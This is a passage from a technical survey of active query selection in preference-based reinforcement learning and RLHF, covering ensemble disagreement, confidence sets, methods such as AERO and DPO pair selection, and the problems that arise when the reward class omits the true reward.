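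*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a Laplace approximation. It trains one network and treats the final layer as a linear reward whose features come from the layers below. It approximates the posterior by a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the slope-weighted version of Σ. The confidence set is therefore again an ellipsoid, but with learned features instead of known ones. The final layer of the paper's language model has about 512 weights, so the matrix has about 262,000 entries, compared with about 5 × 10¹⁵ for a matrix covering all 70 million weights.

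However, the approximation ignores uncertainty about the features. If the network has not learned to distinguish a broken vase from an intact one, two trajectories that differ only in this respect have the same features, so their feature difference and the estimated uncertainty are both zero. The members of an ensemble might disagree about the two trajectories if they have learned different features.

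With 1,400 comparisons labeled by another reward model, the trained reward model predicted 59.7% of test preferences correctly, compared with 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. It is unclear how much of this gain came from seeking uncertainty. The method can choose the second response in a pair for its strength, for the uncertainty of the outcome, or for a mix of the two. The mix gave the 59.7%, but uncertainty alone gave 59.6% and strength alone 59.3%. In a single run with 3,500 comparisons, choosing for strength did best at 63.5%, ahead of uncertainty at 58.7% and random pairs at 54.9%.

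### When all members make the same mistake

The main objection to ensembles is that their members can agree because they share an error. They learn from the same answers, and for language models they often start from the same pretrained network. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of each of J members into a shared part c and an individual part u. If these parts are independent,

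variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores. The shared part does not appear in the second line. Take five members whose shared error has variance 0.9 and whose individual errors have variance 0.1. The error of their average has variance 0.92, but their disagreement is only 0.08. If the two variances are the other way round, the error falls to 0.28 and the disagreement rises to 0.72. The first ensemble would lead an agent to skip far more questions, although it is much less accurate.

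No calculation on the members' scores can reveal the error they all share, because every score would stay the same if the true quality of each response were higher by some amount and each member's error were lower by the same amount. A confidence set avoids this problem if the true reward is in the reward class. The set contains every function in the class that fits the answers, including ones that training would never find, so the true reward counts towards the set's width even if all the trained networks miss it.

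Afrin and Shihab measured how much errors overlap among language models and reward models that score responses. Four such judges from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true number for the four judges may be somewhat higher than 1.5, because the study used another judge as the standard of quality, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that the four share. Reward networks for robots usually don't start from a common pretrained network, so their errors may overlap less.

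According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that, for language reward models, choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual errors, which Gleave and Irving attributed partly to the ensemble members' common origin.

One remedy is to make the members differ more before they learn from comparisons. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles performed better when the members were pretrained separately than when only their later training differed. All the members still shared some errors.

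Another approach is to train each member on its own data. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts and tested them on 37,614 new comparisons, with a language model as the oracle. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of comparisons in the lowest-variance tenth and 59.4% in the highest-variance tenth. Disagreement was clearly informative in this test, but the highest-variance tenth contained only about 17% of all the errors. The ensemble was also wrong on 8% of comparisons in the lowest-variance tenth, where a trigger would be least likely to prompt a query.

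Formenti and colleagues also trained two language models to produce pairs of responses on which the ensemble disagrees, which people could then judge. After this training, the share of pairs with both high disagreement and a wrong prediction rose from 4.4% to about 9.6%, but the share of all pairs with a wrong prediction fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. This method can't search for errors that the ensemble members share.

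Finding errors that the reward models share requires information from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab propose checking the ensemble against two other measures of quality whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge. With 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, the guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

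An agent that learns from people can get an outside check on its ensemble by asking them about a random sample of the pairs it would otherwise skip. Suppose the ensemble predicts with 95% probability which trajectory people will prefer in each of 200 such pairs. If these probabilities are right, people should contradict about 10 of the predictions. If the ensemble has the preference reversed in 8% of the pairs, they would contradict about 24, which is too many to be chance. The check would use 200 questions from a budget of 1,000 like the one in the drone study, so a trigger based on an ensemble is worthwhile only if it saves more than 200 questions.

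## Choosing which comparisons to buy when training language models

A robot has to run an episode to produce each trajectory for comparison, but a language model can quickly write 20 responses to one prompt. Twenty responses make 190 possible pairs, so an algorithm must decide which prompts to have labelled and which two responses to show for each. A query trigger makes the first decision. Most methods for language models omit the trigger and request one comparison for every prompt.

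Many of these methods train the language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without fitting a separate reward model. A comparison can then be a useful training example even if it provides little information about the reward.

### AERO: asking only about contested prompts

*AERO* makes both decisions. In each round it processes a batch of 128 prompts:

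1. The language model writes 20 responses to each prompt.
2. Each of the 20 members of an ensemble votes for the response to which it gives the highest reward. AERO computes the vote entropy for each prompt, which is zero if the vote is unanimous.
3. AERO splits the batch into prompts with low and high vote entropy, using a threshold that it recomputes for each batch.
4. For a prompt with high vote entropy, AERO draws one member at random and takes that member's favourite response. It pairs this with the response whose reward difference from the favourite varies most across the ensemble, and sends the pair to the oracle.
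5. For a prompt with low vote entropy, AERO takes the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident, and uses that prediction as the label.
6. The language model trains on both kinds of label. The ensemble trains only on the oracle's.

If the ensemble also trained on its own labels, its guesses would count as evidence. Its members' predictions could then come to agree, and AERO would stop querying the oracle, even though no one had confirmed that the predictions were right. For the first eight rounds, AERO sends every prompt to the oracle so that the ensemble has 1,024 oracle labels to start from.

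In steps 4 and 5, AERO also discards pairs that the individual members predict to be near-ties. It drops a pair if the average entropy of the members' predictions is above 0.6. For a single prediction, that means a probability between 29% and 71%.

The threshold in step 3 comes from Otsu's method, a technique for separating light and dark areas of an image. It picks the split that maximises

w₀·w₁·(u₀ − u₁)²

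where w₀ and w₁ are the fractions of prompts in the two groups and u₀ and u₁ are the groups' average vote entropies. Suppose a batch has six prompts with vote entropies of 0, 0, 0.20, 0.69, 0.69 and 1.04. Splitting them in the middle gives 0.137, and no other split gives more than 0.096, so AERO sends three prompts to the oracle.

Now suppose the ensemble has learned a lot. It votes unanimously on three prompts, and a single member dissents on each of the other three, which gives each of those a vote entropy of 0.20. Otsu's method still separates the two groups, so AERO again sends three prompts. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it would send none. Because AERO's threshold is relative to the batch, the query rate need not fall towards zero as the ensemble learns. A fixed threshold on the width, by contrast, stops all queries once the set is narrow enough.

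The query rate stayed level in the experiments. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, AERO made roughly 5,500 queries per hundred rounds throughout training, or 43% of the prompts. The threshold is only part of the reason, because the average vote entropy didn't fall either. It was 0.44 early in training and 0.49 late. This may be because vote entropy is also high when several responses are about equally good, and more answers won't change that.

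### What AERO saved

The experiments used prompts from the standard UltraFeedback collection and the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B as the oracle. The main external test was AlpacaEval 2, where a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with fixed reference responses. The table gives win rates corrected for response length, with the number of oracle queries in brackets. Online DPO has the oracle compare two ordinary responses to every prompt. COPO adds a bonus for unfamiliar responses, and SEA uses an ensemble both to choose pairs and to label some of them.

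| | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1% | 10.1% | 29.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.8% (64,000) | 12.9% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| COPO | 11.1% (64,000) | 12.5% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| SEA | 11.5% (45,300) | 14.2% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 11.7% (27,300) | 15.3% (31,500) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer queries than SEA and about half as many as online DPO, and its win rate was at least as high. Only on Qwen is its lead in win rate clearly larger than the variation between runs. The results for AERO, SEA and COPO on the two smaller models are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter models had similar scores. With a correction for style, AERO scored 17.2%, online DPO 17.7% and the untrained model 17.0%.

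Changing one part of AERO at a time on the smallest model shows where the saving comes from:

- Sending the same share of prompts to the oracle at random gave a lower average win rate at every query budget. Choosing prompts by disagreement therefore helps.
- Always sending the 46% of prompts with the highest vote entropy gave practically the same final win rate as Otsu's method.
- Without the near-tie filter, the win rate was only slightly lower.
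- Sending prompts to the oracle when the ensemble's most confident label was still doubtful raised the number of queries to about 38,000 and slightly lowered the win rate.

A further test suggests that AERO still makes far too many queries. When it sent only the 15% of prompts with the highest vote entropy, the model beat its untrained version 66.2% of the time after 10,400 queries. With Otsu's method, the win rate was 63.8% to 64.6% after about 27,000 queries. The 15% version ran only once, and the same reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the higher win rate may be chance, but there is no sign that the extra 17,000 queries helped.

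The labels that AERO's ensemble assigns without querying the oracle are not very accurate. When the oracle checked 6,381 of them, it agreed with 76.4%. The oracle always prefers the response with the higher score, so every disagreement is an error by the ensemble, not noise. The language model evidently learned well, at least on average, even though nearly a quarter of these labels were wrong. For a person whose taste differs from what the ensemble predicts, the errors may be concentrated on the preferences that make that person unusual.

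### ADPO: an earlier way to skip queries

Ji and colleagues had already combined purchased labels with free ones in 2024. Their algorithm, ADPO, buys a label only when the language model predicts similar rewards for two responses. Unlike AERO, it doesn't use an ensemble or choose among many responses.

Ji and colleagues trained zephyr-7b-beta on a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. With about half the labels, ADPO beat ordinary DPO, which used all of them, by 0.35% on a collection of standard benchmarks. That difference is small, so the useful result is that half the labels were enough. The experiment doesn't show how much ADPO's choice of labels helped, because ordinary DPO might have done nearly as well with a random half.

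### Buying one comparison for every prompt

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger saving without skipping any prompts. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and added an ensemble of 100 small networks to its reward model. Each member includes a fixed random network, which keeps the members' predictions different where there is no comparison data. For every prompt, the language model writes 16 responses. The algorithm then requests a comparison of the two responses for which the predicted probability that one beats the other varies most across the ensemble.

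In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral." Comparing the high-variance pair provides information about the task, while comparing the low-variance pair could at most reveal a preference for one wording.

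With fewer than 20,000 labels, this algorithm matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Offline RLHF is the standard two-stage pipeline, with all comparisons drawn from the untrained model. The new algorithm differs from it in at least three ways:

- It updates both models after every 64 comparisons, so later comparisons involve better responses.
- It adds a small positive constant to the training signal, which stops the language model from collapsing partway through training.
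- It chooses pairs by the ensemble's disagreement.

The tenfold saving comes from all three together. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updates continuously but compares two of the 16 responses at random. It did much better than offline RLHF, and choosing the pair by disagreement did better still. The saving over this version would isolate the value of choosing the pair, and it would have to be less than tenfold.

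They also project that a million labels would be worth a billion offline ones. They got this number by fitting a curve to each method's win rates and extending it. The offline curve has to extend to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment, so a small error in its slope could greatly change the result, though the measured saving is impressive even without the projection.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, estimate uncertainty with a matrix instead of an ensemble. They treat the last layer of a reward model as a linear reward and choose the batch of comparisons that maximises the determinant of

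sum over comparisons of p(1 − p)·x xᵀ

where x is the difference between the two responses' features and p is the predicted probability that the first wins. A larger determinant means a smaller confidence ellipsoid. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a pair that looks even and about 0.05 for one that looks decided at 95%. The rule therefore favours responses with very different features but similar rewards.

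Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on three language models and two sets of prompts, with five runs each and a reward model as the annotator. Their rule and a variant that also takes earlier comparisons into account produced the best reward models and varied least between runs. They did better than an otherwise similar rule without p(1 − p), so considering how predictable the answer is seems to help. Smaller batches also worked better. Shen and colleagues plot performance against the number of labels but do not give an overall figure for how many labels their rule saves.

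### Pairs with a large difference in quality

For DPO, the comparison that is most informative about the reward may not be the best one to train on. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested this by having 30 language models respond to each prompt and comparing different ways of choosing one pair of responses per prompt. An ensemble estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and another language model judged the chosen pair.

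Two new rules aim to select pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws reward functions at random and pairs the best response under one with the worst response under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible probability of beating the other. The table compares these rules with others by their improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement is averaged over four benchmarks for DPO and measured on RewardBench 2 for a separate reward model.

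| Rule for choosing the pair | After DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Highest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely best responses (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One large and one small Qwen 3 model, no label | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random for DPO and no better for reward models. DTS did worse than random for both. It tends to pick two good responses, which helps keep regret low but gives DPO little contrast to learn from.

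DPO training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training on 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the complete dataset without active selection.

The rule in the last row of the table takes one response from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and one from a model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It buys no labels, yet it had the best average after DPO. Much of the benefit of DPO in this test therefore seems to come from the contrast between a strong response and a weak one, and very little from learning what the judge prefers. However, the rule produced by far the worst reward model and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. It would also be no use for learning particular people's tastes, because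 it collects no preferences from them.

### Are near-ties worth buying?

AERO discards near-ties, and Melikidze and colleagues look for the opposite. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the pairs most in need of a label. Their aim is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a fixed collection. With a linear reward, each pair has a confidence interval for its reward difference. If the whole interval is above zero, the direction is settled, and it doesn't matter that the interval may be wide. They therefore buy the pair with the highest value of

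half the width of the interval − |estimated reward difference|

This value is positive only if the interval contains zero. AURORA queries only when a decision is undecided, and this rule applies the same idea to each pair separately.

Zhao and Jun give an example with d pairs that each test a different feature. The reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small ε. A rule that always buys a label for the pair with the widest confidence interval spreads its labels almost evenly, and needs on the order of d/ε² of them to determine which response is better in every pair. Their rule stops buying labels early for the pairs with a difference of 1, and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

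The disagreement with AERO is narrower than it looks, because a prediction can be close to 50% for two different reasons. Consider three pairs, and suppose that an ensemble has two members whose predictions lie at the two ends of each interval:

| Pair | Interval for the reward difference | Half-width minus estimate | Average entropy | AERO's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction unknown | −2 to 2 | 2 | 0.37 | Keeps it |
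| Known near-tie | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.69 | Drops it |
| Only the size unknown | 1 to 5 | −1 | 0.31 | Keeps it |

Both methods would buy the pair whose direction is unknown. The members' average prediction for it is 50%, but each member's prediction is confident, so it passes the filter. AERO never buys the known near-tie, while Zhao and Jun's method would buy it once no pair had a higher value. Zhao and Jun's method would avoid the pair where only the size is unknown, but AERO could buy it because the members disagree about its reward difference as much as they do for the first pair.

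Which is better depends on what the labels are for. If a reward model has to rank every pair correctly, labelers have to resolve the near-ties. If the aim is a language model that gives good responses, ranking a response above one that is only slightly better does little harm. Avoiding that mistake can also take a huge number of answers from labelers, as in the earlier example of a near-tie.

The experiments don't settle the question. Zhao and Jun used recorded human choices from a well-known set of conversations and trained a linear reward on features from a frozen language model. Averaged over 50 runs, rewards trained on the pairs their rule selected predicted held-out choices more accurately than rewards trained on pairs selected at random or by four other rules. They also tended to pick better responses out of eight, although some of the differences could be chance. Choosing the pairs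 with the smallest estimated difference, ignoring width, worked less well at first. In an artificial test with 40 near-ties that all depended on the same feature, this simpler rule did worst because it kept selecting those pairs and provided too little data on the other features.

AERO's filter made little difference in its own test, but the test could hardly have shown a benefit because the oracle was a noiseless reward model, which labeled even near-ties correctly. A filter would have more wrong labels to exclude with people, whose answers to near-ties are close to coin flips. I expect a sensible rule would buy labels for near-ties only while the interval is still wide, which both approaches do to some extent.

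Earlier answers can also determine which response a user prefers in a pair, even when a neural reward model's prediction is still uncertain. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, give the example of a user who trades accuracy against clarity in computer code. Their method, MPG-DPO, uses inexpensive automatic checks to score each response on such qualities, and infers from the user's past choices which trade-offs are acceptable.

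Suppose the user once accepted a loss of one point of clarity for two points of accuracy, and another time gave up one point of accuracy for one point of clarity. If the trade-off is linear and the user made no mistakes, a point of clarity is worth between one and two points of accuracy. A response that loses a point of clarity and gains half a point of accuracy must then be worse, so there is no need to ask the user. If it gains 1.5 points, the earlier choices don't settle which response the user prefers. This range is again a confidence set, but it uses two understandable features instead of a network's internal ones. The approach works only if the automatic scores cover what the user cares about.

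### Comparing the savings fairly

The reported savings range from about a third to more than nine tenths, but they measure different things:

| Method | Who supplied the labels | Compared with | Fewer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADPO | An existing dataset | DPO on all the labels | About 50% |
| AERO | A reward model without noise | SEA | 30% to 40% |
| AERO | A reward model without noise | Online DPO | 51% to 57% |
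| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model with simulated noise | Offline RLHF | Over 90% |
| DRTS and DeltaUCB | A language model | Random pairs, for DPO | At least 83% |

Only the last row compares chosen pairs with random ones under the same training method, and in that row a rule without labels did slightly better. AERO's test against random prompts is equally fair, and AERO won it, but the result is a higher win rate at each budget, not a number of labels saved. The figure of over 90% would probably shrink most in a fairer comparison, because its baseline never learns from its own improved responses.

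No people answered questions during any of these training runs, which matters for timing as well as noise. A full run on the smaller models has 500 updates, and AERO needs about 55 answers each time before it can continue. A reward model supplies these in seconds, but human annotators would have to be available throughout the run, or the computers would stand idle. Larger batches would reduce the waiting, but Shen and colleagues found that their rule works better with small ones.

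AERO also uses more computing than online DPO. Over three runs with the smallest model, it took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with about 67 for online DPO, mainly because it generates ten times as many responses. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the extra computing costs less than $200. But AERO made 110,000 fewer queries, which would have cost about $143,000 at the $1.30 per human label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated. Even with machine labels at one or two cents each, those queries would have cost $1,100 to $2,200.

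The calculation could be quite different for larger models, whose responses cost more to generate. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that getting responses from 30 language models for each prompt is expensive, and present their saving as a reduction in labels. The ensemble itself rarely adds much to the cost. In the study by Asghari and colleagues, 100 members increased the number of parameters by well under 5% because they shared the same large network.

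### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection when training modern language models with online DPO. The tested strategy picks prompts by entropy, then filters pairs by their difference in reward. Results were similar across several judges, including GPT-5.

The proposed explanation is that modern models already know a great deal from pretraining and that their own responses provide a wide choice of pairs. If almost any pair gives the model useful information, looking for the best one helps less. This would also explain why the random version in the study by Asghari and colleagues did so much better than offline RLHF. The experiments used small models, and it is unclear whether the same holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

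A negative result for one selection strategy doesn't rule out others. That strategy starts from entropy, which mixes ignorance with noise, whereas AERO's selection by disagreement beat a random choice of prompts. The training method may also matter. Asghari and colleagues tried methods that, like DPO, don't use a separate reward model, but none was competitive with their own.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) adds two reasons why savings may not carry over from one project to another. Its researchers expect different selection methods to perform about equally on very noisy data. They also trained two language models on the same three selections of comparisons and found that the models differed markedly in how well they did on each. Labels selected using one model may therefore suit its successor poorly, whereas a random set is not biased toward either model. This could cancel out much of the original saving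 for a developer who wants to reuse the same human labels for several generations of models.

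## What happens when the set does not contain the true reward

When an agent skips a query, it relies on its confidence set to predict a comparison that nobody has made. Nearly all guarantees for these predictions assume that the reward class contains the true reward function, which Wang and colleagues call realizability. If this assumption is false, the functions left in the set can agree with each other and all be wrong. The set's width is then small, so the agent stops making queries and receives no more answers that could correct the error.

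### One gap in the class, three outcomes

Suppose the delivery robot's owner values a parcel at 1, a broken vase at −3 and muddy footprints on the carpet at −2. The reward class has the same four members as before, with a vase costing 1, 2, 3 or 5, and no term for mud. The robot uses P2R with ε₀ = 0.25 and exact labels, as in the toy run. In the reference trajectory it delivers nothing and does no damage. What happens next depends on the first trajectory that the learner submits:

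| First trajectory | Label | Cost of a vase in the remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks one vase | −3 | 3 |
| Breaks one vase and leaves mud | −5 | 5 |
| Breaks two vases and leaves mud | −8 | None left |

In the first two cases, one candidate fits the label exactly. The width is then zero for every pair, so P2R never makes another query. In the second case, the robot also has the wrong cost for a vase, because the candidates could account for the owner's dislike of mud only by attributing it to the vase. In the third case, the candidates predict −2, −4, −6 and −10, all too far from −8, so the set is empty. This failure is better because a developer would notice it, although an inaccurate label could also have caused it.

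Suppose the robot finds a muddy shortcut that lets it deliver one more parcel per trip. All four candidates assign this change a value of +1, so the robot would not ask about it even before receiving any answers. In fact, the change lowers the true reward by 1 on every trip.

Other confidence sets never become empty, so emptiness can't reveal that the true reward is missing. P-OMLE compares each function with the best-fitting member of the class, so that member always stays in the set, however badly it fits. With an ellipsoid whose features omit mud, two trajectories that differ only in mud have the same features, so the width for that pair is zero. Surprising answers can't change this, because the matrix Σ doesn't depend on the answers. An ensemble also gives no warning when its members share an error.

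### Answers that fit the wrong reward

The link function can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that if it is unknown, even unlimited comparisons among a fixed set of outcomes may not be enough to identify the best policy. In their three-outcome example, the oracle picks s₁ over s₂ 70% of the time, s₂ over s₃ 80%, and s₁ over s₃ 90.3%. These percentages fit the logistic function, but they also fit a function that equals 0.5 + x up to x = 0.3 and then rises about half as steeply.

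A safe action always leads to s₂. A risky one leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ with probability 0.39. (These probabilities are corrected. The paper prints them the other way round, which would make the safe action better under both functions.)

| Link function | Reward of s₁ | Reward of s₂ | Reward of s₃ | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 | 0 |
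| Alternative | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 | 0 |

An agent that assumes the wrong function would find a reward that fits every answer, so its set would narrow as usual. The harm is small in this example because the wrong action loses about 1% of the difference between the best and worst outcomes, and the two functions favour different actions only if the probability of s₁ is between 0.60 and 0.62. Comparisons with a fourth outcome could tell the functions apart. If that outcome lost to s₂ 70% of the time, it should lose to s₁ 84.5% of the time under the logistic function and 85.2% under the alternative, a difference that would take about 30,000 answers to detect.

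An oracle without noise can do more damage because its answers reveal only the order of the outcomes. In Wang and colleagues' version, rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for s₁, s₂ and s₃ fit the answers as well as rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 do, but only the latter make an even gamble between s₁ and s₃ better than the safe action.

An agent that assumes logistic noise can rule out both reward functions. Suppose its class has a third member, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Under the logistic model, perfectly consistent answers are more likely when reward differences are larger, so this member fits best. With δ = 10%, the radius is ln 30, or about 3.4, and after 15 comparisons of each of the three pairs the set excludes both of the other members, whichever is true. The agent then wrongly concludes that the gamble and the safe action are equally good, even though all the answers were correct.

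### Learning only which policy is better

Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid the problem of the unknown link function by giving up on the size of differences. They assume that the link function is smooth, symmetric and increasing, but the algorithm doesn't need its formula. The algorithm keeps no set of reward functions and repeats three steps:

1. Add a small random change to the policy's parameters.
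2. Run the old and the new policy to get N pairs of batches, with D trajectories in each batch, and ask the oracle which batch in each pair is better on average.
3. If the new policy wins the majority, move the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise, move them in the opposite direction.

After T rounds, the remaining slope of the policy's value is at most of order

√n·(√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0)·N^(1/4)) + √ε_D)

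Here n is the number of parameters, σ′(0) is the slope of the link function at zero, and ε_D is the difference in value below which comparing batches of size D may favour the worse policy. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many comparisons per round. When the slope of the policy's value is near zero, small changes to the policy hardly affect its value, but the policy may not be the best overall.

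Zhang and Ying compared this with ZPG, their earlier method, which inverts the logistic function to estimate how large a difference is. Both learned to control two simulated robots, with these average final returns over 50 runs:

| Oracle's link function | ZPG, HalfCheetah | Sign-SZPO, HalfCheetah | ZPG, Hopper | Sign-SZPO, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1,734 | 1,589 | 3,079 | 3,055 |
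| Linear | 1,346 | 1,542 | 2,831 | 3,006 |

When the oracle switched to a linear link function, ZPG's return fell by 22% and 8%, while Sign-SZPO's fell by 3% and 2%. Sign-SZPO needs many answers for this robustness because it has no query trigger. Each run used 1,000 pairs of trajectories, and 101 simulated oracles judged every pair.

Comparing single trajectories can also favor the worse policy. In an example from Zhang and Ying, one policy always earns 1. Another earns 2 with probability q, and otherwise earns 5 a fifth of the time and nothing the rest of the time. The second policy earns 1 + q on average, so it is better for any q above 0. But if the oracle always picks the trajectory with the higher reward, the second policy wins only 0.2 + 0.8q of the comparisons, which is less than half when q is below 0.375. With q = 0.3, it wins 44% of the time. Comparing batches of 25 trajectories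 raises that to about 80%, if people can judge the average of each batch.

### Leaving room for imperfect answers

Another response is to keep the confidence set but make it tolerate some false answers. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) reports that earlier methods for narrowing down candidate reward functions are highly vulnerable to such answers. For example, if an agent deletes every candidate that disagrees with an answer, a single false answer can permanently remove the true reward.

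Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, allow for systematic errors by giving each source of answers an error budget ω. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the agent's trajectory with one from a reference policy. If p* is the probability that an ideal oracle would pick the agent's trajectory and p is the probability that a given source does, the budget requires

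sum over episodes of |p − p*| ≤ ω

The algorithm widens the radius of its set by an amount that grows with ω. It also gives less weight to answers about pairs that were very uncertain when it collected the answers, which limits how far biased answers can shift the estimate. Regret here is the shortfall in the agent's win rate against the reference policy, summed over episodes. If the agent already knows how the environment works, the regret is of order √(K/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on the number of features. Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have worst-case regret below the larger of √(K/M) and ω.

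Suppose four sources judge 10,000 episodes and each is off by one percentage point on average, so ω is 100. The bound is then 50 + 100 = 150. An optimistic agent that treats the answers as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K, which here is 10,000, the maximum possible. Its confidence set is too small to guarantee that it contains the true reward, and the agent can keep choosing actions that look good only because of the error.

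The developer has to supply an upper limit on ω, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low. The default suggested by Shi and colleagues, √(K/M), would be 50 in the example, half the true value. A limit that is too high makes the set wider than necessary. The algorithm collects all M answers in every episode, or 40,000 in total. If it used a query trigger, a wider set would cause more queries.

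An error budget handles occasional lapses better than it handles a feature missing from the reward model. The owner's dislike of mud affects the answer whenever two trajectories differ in how much mud they involve, so treating its effect as error would make ω grow with the number of such episodes. The method also assumes a known link function.

### Preferences that no reward function fits

Any reward function implies that preferences are transitive: if people usually pick A over B and B over C, they must usually pick A over C. Wang and colleagues cite experiments from 1969 in which people's choices violated transitivity. Suppose that people pick route A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first and predicts that people pick A over C 60% of the time, when they actually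 do so 40% of the time. More comparisons would make the agent more confident in this wrong prediction.

Without a reward function, there is no optimal policy in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues instead look for a von Neumann winner, a policy, possibly random, that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. One always exists. In the example, it takes routes A and B one sixth of the time each and route C two thirds of the time. Against A, its win rate is

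(1/6)·0.5 + (1/6)·0.1 + (2/3)·0.6 = 0.5

and the same calculation gives 0.5 against B and C.

To find this policy, the agent learns a preference function M(τ, τ′), the probability that people pick τ over τ′. It can keep a confidence set of such functions, much as P-OMLE does for rewards. Learning the preferences takes on the order of d_M·ln|M|/ε² episodes, where |M| is the number of candidate preference functions and d_M is their eluder dimension. The factor 1/α² disappears because the agent no longer converts probabilities into rewards. But the agent has more to learn, since a preference function over 100 unrelated trajectories has 4,950 unknown probabilities, while a reward function has 99 unknown differences. This approach also still depends on realizability, because the class of preference functions must contain the true one.

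If a reward does exist, the von Neumann winner may not maximise it. In the gambling example with q = 0.3, the second policy earns more on average but loses most comparisons, so the von Neumann criterion favours the first.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) pursues a similar goal for language models, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model. It proves that a standard method, which samples only from its current policy, can need a number of samples exponential in 1/β. On one problem with β = 0.01, that method still has a 90% chance of being far from the goal after 1.8 billion samples. The paper's algorithm avoids this exponential dependence by also sampling from an opponent chosen to expose poorly explored comparisons. The algorithm doesn't fit a preference function, but it assumes that the class of policies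 contains the target of almost every update, which is another form of realizability.

### Checking pairs that seem settled

A practical check is to test whether even the best-fitting function explains the answers. In the example with three routes, 100 comparisons of A and C would be enough to show that a forecast of 60% is wrong. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, mention earlier methods of this kind, in which a robot flags human input that none of its hypotheses can explain. But this check would find no problem in the first two cases of the mud example, because the only label fits perfectly.

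When a person neglects something while demonstrating a task, a robot can form wrong beliefs, and active learning then uses its first queries to correct them. The robot built by Merker and colleagues instead identifies the neglected features from the demonstrations, discards its beliefs about them, and asks about them while telling the person what to look at. In simulation, discarding these beliefs improved results by up to 30.8% over standard active learning when queries were few. The method works only for features on the robot's list, so it would not help with mud, which is not on the list.

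An agent can look for unknown gaps by sending the oracle a random sample of the pairs it skipped. Suppose the robot forecasts a 73% preference for one option in every settled pair, and mud reverses the preference in 10% of them. The oracle's answers would then contradict 31.5% of the forecasts instead of 27%, and detecting the difference with 95% reliability would take about 1,000 audited pairs. If mud mattered in only 1% of pairs, it would take about 100,000. About ten would be enough if the robot audited only pairs that differ in mud, but it would have to know to check mud. The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes training a classifier on a small audit set to find the situations in which feedback is unreliable, and then concentrating queries there. It describes a test but gives no results.

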